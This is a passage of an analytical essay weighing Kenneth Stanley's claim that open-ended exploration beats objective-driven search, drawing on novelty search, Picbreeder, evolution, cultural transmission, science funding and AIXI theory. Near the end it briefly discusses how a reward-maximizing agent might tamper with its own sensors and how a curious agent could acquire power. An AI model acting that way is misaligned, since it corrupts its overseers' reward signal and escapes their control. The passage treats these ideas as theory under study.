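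Both experiments show that exploration can preserve useful things that selecting for resemblance to the goal would have discarded. The maze experiment also shows that exploration can reach a goal set in advance, which Picbreeder doesn't show.

### The same picture from a different network

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared the original skull network with one they trained to draw the same picture. First they rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave a network with the same layout random weights (connection strengths) and trained it to match the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

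The trained network produces a picture that looks identical to the evolved network's, but the networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight only smears or distorts the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this difference more abstractly, as two networks that match in everything an observer sees but respond differently to interventions.

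Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means the network handles a single concept, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places. Entangled means concepts that should be separate interfere with each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. They compare it to badly organized software, where someone has pasted the same calculation into many files and fixing one part of the code breaks another.

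They think the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so the skull inherited a mechanism for symmetry. The trained network had the finished picture as its target from the start, and it learned the two sides separately. If that's right, the way one reaches a result affects what one can build next, even when the result is perfect.

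Like the earlier maze work, Woolley and Stanley's study found that evolving toward a target can produce larger networks. In the medium maze, the networks that reached the goal averaged 66.7 connections when NEAT scored them on closeness to the goal, and 24.6 when it scored them on novelty. Woolley and Stanley's re-evolved versions of the Simple image averaged 23 connections, against 5 in the original. But the attempts they display for all six targets were about the same size, with between 15 and 34 connections, even though the original skull had 57 and the original butterfly 75. Network size may therefore depend partly on how NEAT adds structure over a long run, and not only on having a target.

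Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than ordinary training, and they leave open what causes the difference. Human taste, networks that start small, and the lack of a target may all contribute. They found the same pattern in two other Picbreeder images, but a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. They also had not tried training a network on many different skulls, which might force it to learn symmetry once and use it everywhere.

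Kumar and colleagues connect the skull with larger models through examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Both models are old now, and GPT-4 had already stopped making the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training may have hidden the underlying problem without fixing it, just as the trained skull looks flawless. That is possible, but then correct answers alone can't refute the hypothesis. Refuting it would require looking inside the model, or finding that it adapts easily to problems unlike anything in its training.

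Woolley and Stanley had presented the skull image as something a search could not reach by aiming at it. Fourteen years later, a gradient descent search aimed directly at the image produced an exact copy, which is the more awkward result for the stepping-stone argument. The target was therefore deceptive for the earlier evolutionary search but not for gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley's definition allows for this, since a problem counts as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time.

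However, gradient descent failed when Kumar and colleagues ran it on the evolved network's original, irregular structure, so the layout mattered too. The training data also gave the correct colour of every point in the finished picture. Nobody has equivalent data for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the result is less reassuring about ambitious goals than it first seems.

### Where novelty search struggles

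Some problems are deceptive for novelty search too. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Every spot there counted as new, but reaching it didn't help the robots learn to navigate mazes. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which isn't significantly different from the 2 solved by scoring robots on closeness to the goal.

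In another test, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, so each behaviour was described by 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than how many easy but pointless ways there are to behave differently. The enclosed maze had few of these, while the open maze had endless ones even though each behaviour was described by only two numbers.

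A large space of possible behaviours can still cause problems, because novelty search can start revisiting old behaviours if its archive is too small. *BR-NS* (2021) illustrates this with a simulated four-legged "ant", whose path it records at 16 points, giving 32 numbers. Even if we only distinguish high from low values of each number, there are more than four billion combinations, and an archive of a few thousand covers very few of them.

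Longer routes are also harder for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested it on four mazes. Novelty search succeeded in 49 runs on the medium maze and 48 on the hard one, but only 39 and 24 on two more difficult mazes, even after the number of neighbours was adjusted for each maze.

A machine that seeks only novelty could also get stuck watching television static. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) describe this "noisy TV" problem in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, and Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition is meant to rule it out. Momennejad and Raileanu also object that collecting stepping stones isn't enough, because a system may replay an old skill in a similar situation without being able to take the skill apart and recombine the pieces for a different situation.

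### Who decides what counts as new?

Novelty search needs someone to decide which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, explaining that what matters in a maze is reaching a certain place, not how the robot gets there. That choice contains a good deal of information about the goal. If they had recorded how often each robot turned left, the search would have rewarded new numbers of left turns and might have filled the archive with robots spinning near the entrance.

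They tested how much this choice matters. When they blurred the endpoints so that only 16 regions of the maze could be told apart, the search still worked but took about three times as long. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The search couldn't distinguish two robots at the same distance, even if one was stuck in the dead end and the other was on the real route.

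*Agent Spaces* (2021) treats novelty search as a family of methods, each with its own way of mapping agents to behaviours. This is more accurate than "search without an objective", because the experimenter chooses which differences in behaviour count as novel, even without specifying where the robot should go. In Picbreeder, users judged by eye which differences were worth having, according to their own taste. In both cases, people with a good idea of what would be relevant gave the search some guidance.

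This weakens the claim that searchers don't need to know what they want, but it doesn't make the original objective a good guide. The distance score and the novelty score used the same information about where robots stopped, yet the distance score was nearly useless. A person may know which features of a problem matter long before knowing which values of those features lead to a solution. For example, a chef might know that texture matters in a new dish but not whether it should be crisp or soft.

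### Combining novelty with scores

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search doesn't refine a solution after finding one, so they suggest using it to find a rough answer and then optimizing that answer. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with a score for the goal found more exact ones.

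In 2015, Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviours into niches. As Momennejad and Raileanu explain, such algorithms look for the best solution in each niche. A cook working this way would keep her best soup, her best sauce and her best stew. If she wanted only the best soup, she would discard a failed soup that makes an excellent sauce. Here, it replaces her old sauce, and she can develop other dishes from it. She still scores every dish, but compares it only with others of its kind.

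Go-Explore, which Stanley and Lehman helped to develop, is an algorithm for problems where rewards are rare, such as video games that give no points until the player has done many things correctly. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it got there. It returns to one of them and explores from that point, so it doesn't lose a promising position just because the next reward is far away. When it finds a better route to an archived situation, it replaces the old route.

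Kumar and colleagues cite both methods as evidence that searches do better when they can switch goals. Both methods still use scores, but they remove the single ranking that makes every option compete with every other, which is the part of an objective that caused the problem in the maze. A machine built to reach a specified goal can search without that ranking too, so the experiments don't show that such a machine would be bad at pursuing goals.

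### Modest and ambitious objectives

Stanley's distinction between modest and ambitious objectives is useful only if people can tell which kind they have before they know how the project turns out.

In 1961, landing people on the Moon within the decade sounded extremely ambitious, but NASA set it as an objective and did it by 1969. A defender of Stanley could reply, perhaps correctly, that the objective was modest after all because powerful rockets already existed. But if every planned success is judged modest afterward and every failure ambitious, no outcome could count against the theory.

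The number of steps to a goal doesn't show whether pursuing it will work. On Picbreeder, the Warp image took only five generations to evolve, yet none of Woolley and Stanley's 20 runs found it again. Lehman and Stanley mention a more formal approach, checking how closely the score tracks the real distance to the goal. That works on a maze with a known solution, but nobody knows the real distance for an unsolved problem.

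A more practical test of whether a goal is modest is whether someone can list the missing steps. The list may be wrong, but someone can write it down beforehand and check it later. In 1961, nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit or landed one gently on the Moon, but engineers knew they would probably have to do both. People who wanted faster calculation in the early nineteenth century could not have listed the vacuum tube. By this test, goals are modest to different degrees, and a project with several hard but identifiable steps is reasonable to plan.

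Progress also gives some evidence of whether an objective is deceptive. If the score has stopped rising, the objective may be deceptive, and options that look worse are worth trying. But a score can also stall because the problem is slow to solve, and a rising score can still be leading to a dead end.

The results of both tests depend on who or what is searching. Evolution couldn't reach the skull in 30,000 generations, but gradient descent could, and a good engineer can list steps that a beginner can't. A superintelligence could presumably list the missing steps for more goals than people can, which would make those goals modest for it. The stepping-stone argument doesn't include an estimate of how many more goals that would be.

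## Do evolution and human culture invent without a goal?

Mazes and bred pictures are limited evidence for a claim about invention in general. Stanley's broader evidence comes from natural evolution and civilization, which he thinks are the only two open-ended processes in the real world. He told Shapira that evolution started from a single cell and produced photosynthesis, flight and the human mind in what a computer scientist would call one run. No algorithm has come close to that. If evolution and civilization both produced their inventions without a goal, then steering toward goals can't be the main source of invention.

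### Is survival a target or a constraint?

Stanley treats survival and reproduction as a constraint. They work like a driving test, where everyone who passes may drive and a higher mark brings no extra benefit. Humans are no better at reproducing than bacteria, which leave far more offspring and outweigh humans in total, and Stanley thinks humans are better only in being more interesting.

Shapira gave the example of a patch of light-sensitive cells that mutations make more sensitive, and Stanley accepted that selection was optimizing there on a small scale. But he said this doesn't explain why there are so many kinds of living things. A species often does well by avoiding competition, for example by eating something that nothing else eats. Once it exists, other species can evolve to eat it, live on it or hide from it, so each new species is a potential stepping stone to others.

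Stanley's example of a stepping stone is bilateral symmetry, the body plan with matching left and right sides. It appeared early, in animals like flatworms, and he considers it crucial to the later evolution of intelligence. IQ tests on those flatworms would have shown no progress, so a breeder selecting for intelligence would have had no reason to keep them.

This is good evidence that evolution was not aiming at intelligence. But symmetry probably helped the worms move in one direction, so selection could have favoured it for reasons unrelated to brains. Each step could still have been an improvement by some more immediate standard.

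Yudkowsky, who counts natural selection as a real if wasteful optimizer, thinks each step usually was. Many biologists go further and study animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, roughly the number of descendants they leave. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton extended this to relatives. A gene for helping can spread when r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is how many extra offspring the relative gains, and c is how many the helper loses. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring can spread if doing so lets a sibling raise more than two extra.

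Such models make predictions that don't follow from a pass mark. In the 1970s Geoffrey Parker calculated how long a male dung fly should mate before leaving to find another female. Staying longer fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less. His answer was 41 minutes, and real flies stay for about 36. A male that stayed for ten minutes or two hours would also leave offspring, so Stanley's constraint doesn't explain why flies stop close to the optimum.

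Small differences above the pass mark matter because they compound. Suppose one type leaves 1.1 surviving offspring per parent and another leaves 1, so both pass. After 100 generations the first type outnumbers the second by almost 14,000 to one. If there is only room for a thousand animals, the second has probably disappeared.

However, natural selection doesn't always produce steadily fitter organisms. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak matings on the orange males' large territories, and blue-throated males keep yellow ones away by guarding their mates closely. Each type becomes common and then loses ground to the next. Yudkowsky himself writes in *Optimization* that a cycle like this, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, doesn't count as optimization.

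So selection optimizes well over a few generations in a stable setting, and "constraint" describes it poorly there. Over hundreds of millions of years the setting changes, largely because of what evolved earlier, and no single ranking covers everything from the first cell to the human mind. Stanley is right about that longer history, and Yudkowsky can accept this without giving up his own view.

### What does endless invention require?

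The textbook recipe for evolution is variation, heredity and selection. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that these are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for a stream of creative solutions that never dries up. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions for the unlimited kind:

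1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial. On Earth, as Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, put it, this is to survive and physically make a copy of oneself.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
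3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world, since no designer could foresee every opportunity.
4. Nothing in the way bodies are encoded may limit how large or complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left fitness off the list. They think ranking individuals against each other risks blocking promising paths, just as scoring robots by distance did in the maze. They accept that fitness matters in nature but treat it as a changing by-product of the minimal criterion.

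They tested the second condition in a simulated world called Chromaria. Each creature is a coloured shape that starts at the centre and looks for a place whose colours match its own. If it plants itself there, it gets a turn to reproduce. There is no competition, and the bodies of successful planters stay where they are, so their colours give later creatures new places to plant. In the control runs, creatures could not see each other and had only the coloured border and white background to match.

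Soros and Stanley ran ten normal and ten control worlds for 50,000 reproductions each. Every normal world spread beyond its starting state and filled with new colours, and no control world did. The variation in the creatures' paths averaged 1,273 against 380 in one world and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

This supports the second condition, though the experiment's design nearly guaranteed the outcome because the control creatures had very few places to plant. Fifty thousand reproductions also can't show that invention would continue forever. Soros's dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, acknowledges that the field still lacks an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution needs.

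Unlike life on Earth, Chromaria also began with a creature that people had searched for. A creature there can reproduce only if it meets the criterion, so the first one had to meet it already, and Soros and Stanley used novelty search to find one that could.

### Self-copying programs without a fitness function

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether something that copies itself could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as "move the write position left" or "copy this byte". The simulation then repeated three steps:

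1. Pick two programs and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself, including its partner.
3. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.

Nothing scored the programs. The soup was mostly noise for a long time, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the experimenters turned off random mutation.

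Selection can happen without a fitness function. Space in the soup was fixed, so a program that overwrote its partners became more common and everything else became rarer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this implicit competition for scarce resources. In another version, which used the instruction set of a real processor, early replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way. Later ones that used a dedicated memory-copying instruction usually replaced them, even though nobody had set better copying as a goal.

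Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mostly because programs interacted and modified themselves, not because of lucky initial strings or mutations. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that included two of the same researchers, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognizes a single replicator before it spreads, then compared the soup with drawing whole programs at random.

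| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction beat a plain lottery but lost easily to a well-chosen one. The last lottery works best partly because the programs are 64 bytes long, so a 64 makes it easier to line up a copy with its destination. The comparison shows that interaction wasn't an unusually powerful way to search. It doesn't show that uninformed chance is a good way to invent, because the people who designed that lottery knew a 64 would help.

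Replicators had to interact with other programs to spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented copied pieces in the soup from combining into longer ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

Replicators also have to be common enough for the first one to arise by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator arose, even after billions of executions, although one placed in the soup by hand often took over.

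These experiments are good evidence that something new and important can appear without an objective. They are weaker evidence for Stanley's view of how invention works, because a random process doesn't select for what is interesting either. Once replicators exist, the simulation starts to optimize them.

### Knowledge that no one person worked out

Stanley says civilization has no intended final destination. But people have plenty of goals, so the argument for culture has to be different from the one for evolution. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, supplies one in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans dominate the planet mainly because they learn from each other and accumulate knowledge over generations, and much less because individuals reason well.

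One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone who reasoned from what she could observe would drop the other, tedious steps and poison her family over years. The people who follow the whole recipe generally can't say why it works, but they do better by trusting tradition than by trying to improve on it.

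A commenter on *Optimization* makes a similar point about engineers. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he might build a motor vehicle, but with the same brain on a desert island, the best he could manage would probably be a litter or a wooden bicycle.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* objects that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, people can replace a step only if they know what it was for. For example, a family that moved somewhere with a different poisonous root would need to know what the steps in the manioc recipe were for in order to adapt them.

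### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people could improve a technology without understanding it better. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements.

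The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights near the hub lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up faster. Making the weights uneven in the right way shifts the centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start. Few people know about these effects from everyday life.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. Afterwards, each took a ten-question test, picking the faster wheel from a pair in each question.

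Average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the available improvement. But the average test score hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory for the next student. This made no clear difference to speed, and most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about inertia alone searched more narrowly. They mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what moving the centre of mass did. They understood inertia better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. With only two variables, the gain and loss cancelled out, but Derex and colleagues expect a worse result for technologies with many variables.

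The main dispute is about the test. François Osiurak and colleagues noticed that it let students answer "no difference", which was never correct. They built the same wheel in Lyon and used new questions without that option. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding then rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes their follow-up experiment, in which people received partial or degraded information about earlier attempts, and understanding and speed again improved.

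Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Speed rose again. Test scores didn't correlate with speed, but the quality of the written theories did, and it improved over the first four people in each chain. Högberg and colleagues think the original test was flawed because students practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also doubt that moving sliders on a screen can show much about how people learned to make bows and arrows.

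Derex and colleagues themselves found that the students had useful intuitions about where to put the weights. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, says the students avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed.

The strong claim that understanding doesn't improve as technology does therefore looks doubtful. The weaker claim that a chain of people can produce something better than its members can explain still holds up. Derex and Boyd defend it in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, arguing that acquiring skills without learning from others would take individuals too much time and energy. A review of laboratory studies, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, similarly finds that selectively copying successful solutions can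 be enough for improvement. It also reports that culture accumulates more readily in larger groups and when people can teach or talk.

None of this supports invention without a goal. The students had a target and got a score after every attempt, and in Lille they earned more money for faster wheels. The experiment supports Henrich's view, but it shows a group of people optimizing.

### Lucky discoveries and free scientists

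The history of science offers Stanley better examples. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. He had not been looking for this. But people write about discoveries like his, and rarely about the scientists who followed up something odd and found nothing.

Hindsight also distorts our judgment. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described to people a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups different outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome had looked beforehand. People gave higher odds to the outcome they had been told was true. Likewise, once someone knows about penicillin, keeping the dish seems obviously wise, and a planner who would have thrown it out seems foolish.

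A fairer test is to pick scientists before anyone knows how their work will turn out, then count the failures too. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, did this to compare two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first review. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, and renewal depends more on early results.

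They followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with similarly accomplished scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also moved into newer topics and published more flops, papers cited less than anything they had written before. We would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

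The comparison wasn't randomized. The institute tries to pick people who are about to do great work, and matching them on past achievements may not remove that advantage. Its appointments also bring money and prestige, which help attract good students and perhaps citations. So the 96% may overstate the effect of freedom alone.

The scientists in both groups also had goals. Someone with a Hughes appointment might spend five years trying to find out how a particular protein folds, but she could drop the question if a better one came up. The study is good evidence against fixing a project years ahead and punishing early failure, but it doesn't compare having an objective with having none.

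### Programmes that reached their target

The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb and had one ready to test in about three years. That objective hardly seems modest, since in 1942 nobody had produced more than tiny amounts of the materials a bomb needed.

The managers of the Manhattan Project paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the planned gun-type design, where one piece is fired into another. The Los Alamos laboratory dropped that design for plutonium and reorganized around implosion, which squeezes the material from all sides. The project kept its goal but changed its plan, because a rigid plan would have failed.

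Apollo's engineers also had to search. The Moon rocket's huge F-1 engine developed violent pressure waves that could destroy it in an instant, and engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent them. They set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves, then tried one arrangement of metal baffles after another until the waves died out quickly. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. The engineers learned something from each failed design, and they judged every design against the same requirement.

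Stanley could answer that both programmes started from stepping stones that nobody had planned. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938 while trying to identify what formed when neutrons hit uranium, and they weren't looking for a weapon. An atomic bomb project in 1900 would have had no such discovery to build on. This is a strong reply about when a directed programme can start, but in making it Stanley would concede that once the missing steps are visible, a large organized effort gets through them remarkably fast.

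Success stories are misleading here too. Taken alone, Apollo and the Manhattan Project make directed research look more effective than it is, and penicillin does the same for luck. The US campaign against cancer was also directed research. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but fifty years later there was still no general cure. The campaign did pay for research on cancer-causing viruses, which helped scientists identify HIV in the 1980s.

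Penicillin needed both a chance discovery and a search with a clear target. For over a decade after Fleming discovered it, doctors made almost no use of it. Producing enough for an army took a wartime programme in which American researchers tested mould after mould for one that yielded more of the drug.

### Optimization without a planner

The evidence from evolution and culture counts against individual planning much more than against optimization. Flies mate for close to the best possible length of time without calculating it, and the students in Lille ended up with wheels close to the best possible, though few could explain them. Selection and selective copying produced these results by keeping what scored well. Most of the optimization in the world happens this way, without an individual working out the route in advance.

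Stanley also needs cases where keeping the better option played little part. The clearest are those where a new standard of success appeared. Trees made it possible for giraffes to succeed by using long necks to reach leaves, and no ranking of animals from before trees existed would have included that trait. Optimization can then improve the neck, but it doesn't explain why long necks became an advantage.

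Henrich's argument also weakens an inference on Shapira's side. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but if accumulated culture explains much of that, their dominance is weaker evidence of how far planning ability can rise. A reply in the comments on *Optimization* acknowledges that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". A superintelligence that planned better than any one person might still plan worse than a laboratory whose staff can build on a century of results. To outdo the laboratory, it would have to use that accumulated knowledge better than the staff do, or produce new results faster.

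## Is exploration a rival to optimization or a part of it?

Stanley contrasts exploring with pursuing a goal. The strongest reply is that a good optimizer would explore to reach its goal, as people often have to. An agent that tries to maximize expected reward, and takes its own uncertainty into account, will sometimes try things mainly for what it might learn.

### Two pulls on a slot machine

Suppose a gambler has two free pulls, which she can use on either of two slot machines. Each pull pays either $1 or nothing. She knows the old machine pays half the time. The new machine pays some fixed fraction of the time, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

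With only one pull, the machines are equally good, because her possible fractions average one half. With two pulls, she should start with the new machine:

- **Old machine twice:** 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- **New machine first:** 0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 13/12, or about 1.08

If the new machine pays, it is more likely to be one that pays often, so her estimate of the chance that its next pull pays rises to 2/3, and she stays. If it doesn't pay, her estimate falls to 1/3, and she goes back to the old machine. The extra 8 cents come entirely from choosing the second pull based on the first result.

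She should sometimes try the new machine even when it looks worse. If the old one pays 55% of the time and she has only one pull, she should play the old one. But with two pulls, starting with the new machine earns about $1.108 on average, compared with $1.10 for playing the old one twice. She should try the new machine first unless the old one pays more than about 56% of the time. With three pulls, that limit rises to 59%, because she has longer to benefit if the new machine turns out to be good.

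The gambler is a counterexample to Lehman and Stanley's premise that people who pursue a goal drop the options that score badly. A planner who understood mazes would check an unexplored corridor for the same reason the gambler tries the new machine.

### AIXI explores until it is sure

AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, makes the same calculation for every environment a computer program could describe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It takes actions that are likely to reduce its uncertainty in a useful way because they raise the reward it can expect later. Legg, Hutter and Laurent Orseau, who developed much of this theory, co-wrote the paper.

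But AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and it stops once it is certain enough. The gambler likewise has no reason to learn about the new machine on her last pull. Stanley means a search that keeps going.

AIXI can also stop exploring too early. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a learner that only observes can overcome any bias in its prior, given enough data, but an agent that chooses its own experiences might not. Someone convinced that every wild mushroom is deadly will never eat one, and so will never find out otherwise. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad enough prior can trap AIXI in this way. It keeps following one course of action because it expects any other to end its rewards for good.

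*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, argues that planning like AIXI's inherently includes curiosity. But AIXI is an ideal optimizer that no computer can run. The paper warns that realistic agents, which can only learn approximate models, may get stuck unless something drives them to seek diverse experiences. Novelty search is one way to provide that drive.

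### Agents that only want to know

Orseau removed the reward altogether. His knowledge-seeking agents choose whatever they expect to learn most from. One measure of learning is information gain, the agent's uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards:

information gain = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ p × log2 p

Here p is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis, and the sum covers all of its hypotheses. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Tails would show that the coin is fair, a gain of the full bit. Heads would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.08. Since tails has a one in four chance, the expected gain from a flip is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, another flip gains nothing, though the result is still unpredictable.

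*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this information-seeking agent from an entropy-seeking one, which looks for observations it can't predict. When nothing happens by chance, only ignorance makes an observation unpredictable, so looking for surprises is a good way to learn. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in any computable world without chance, both agents eventually do as well as possible by their own standards. But in a world with chance, an entropy-seeking agent might flip the fair coin forever.

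Practical curiosity rewards can fail in the same way. Many of them reward an agent for wrongly predicting what it will see next, so it can get stuck watching television static. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a simulated television in a maze and let an agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a better reward called compression progress. An agent receives this reward when it improves its model so that it can describe its past experience more briefly. It gets no reward for static, which no model can compress, or for a nursery rhyme it knows by heart, because there is nothing left to improve. It gets the most reward from things it only partly understands.

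Genewein and colleagues see other advantages in seeking knowledge. An agent that maximizes reward might tamper with its own sensors to get the highest reward forever, but a knowledge-seeking agent would lose interest once it understood how the tampering worked. It would also have more reason to cooperate, since sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. But curiosity could also be harmful. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open would also acquire power, even without an immediate reward for doing so.

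### Is learning an objective?

One could read these formulas as showing that Stanley has only described an unusual optimizer. Researchers have written down several other drives of this kind. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes agents that maximize their influence over future states and proposes agents that maximize "interactivity", which leads to complex but predictable behaviour.

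Stanley answers that calling open-endedness an objective blurs the distinction between the two. Nobody can measure how far they are from "learn as much as possible", so it isn't an objective in his sense. But an agent that follows this rule still ranks its options, so it is optimizing. Whether to call such an agent an optimizer or an explorer depends on how those words are defined.

Exploration and optimization differ in what an outsider can predict. If we know that a chess engine is trying to win, we can predict the result against a weak player without predicting a single move. Knowing only that an agent seeks information doesn't tell us whether it will end up studying beetles or tax law. According to *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, Stanley worries that people who think of superintelligences as optimizers will choose incomplete safeguards. Calling curiosity an objective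 doesn't address this worry, because the label doesn't make the agent's discoveries easier to predict.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues state novelty and learnability formally, in terms of an observer's predictions. She watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as paintings, theorems or strategies. After seeing the artifacts up to time t, she predicts the one that will appear at a later time T. Her expected error is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The two conditions are:

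- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose the observer solves crosswords by one setter. Novelty means if she stopped learning after the tenth puzzle, there would always be a later one she predicted even worse. Learnability means she predicts the hundredth puzzle better after solving fifty than after solving ten.

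By these formulas, television static is learnable but not novel. Once the observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to a new kind of randomness, unrelated to the last, every switch might surprise her. But the sequence isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

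Whether a system's output is new and instructive depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and instructive, and an alien expert might find nothing new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

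### AlphaGo had a goal

One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to win at Go. Its artifacts are the strategies it produced during training, which included winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. People do better against AlphaGo after studying its games, but it kept finding strategies that could beat them.

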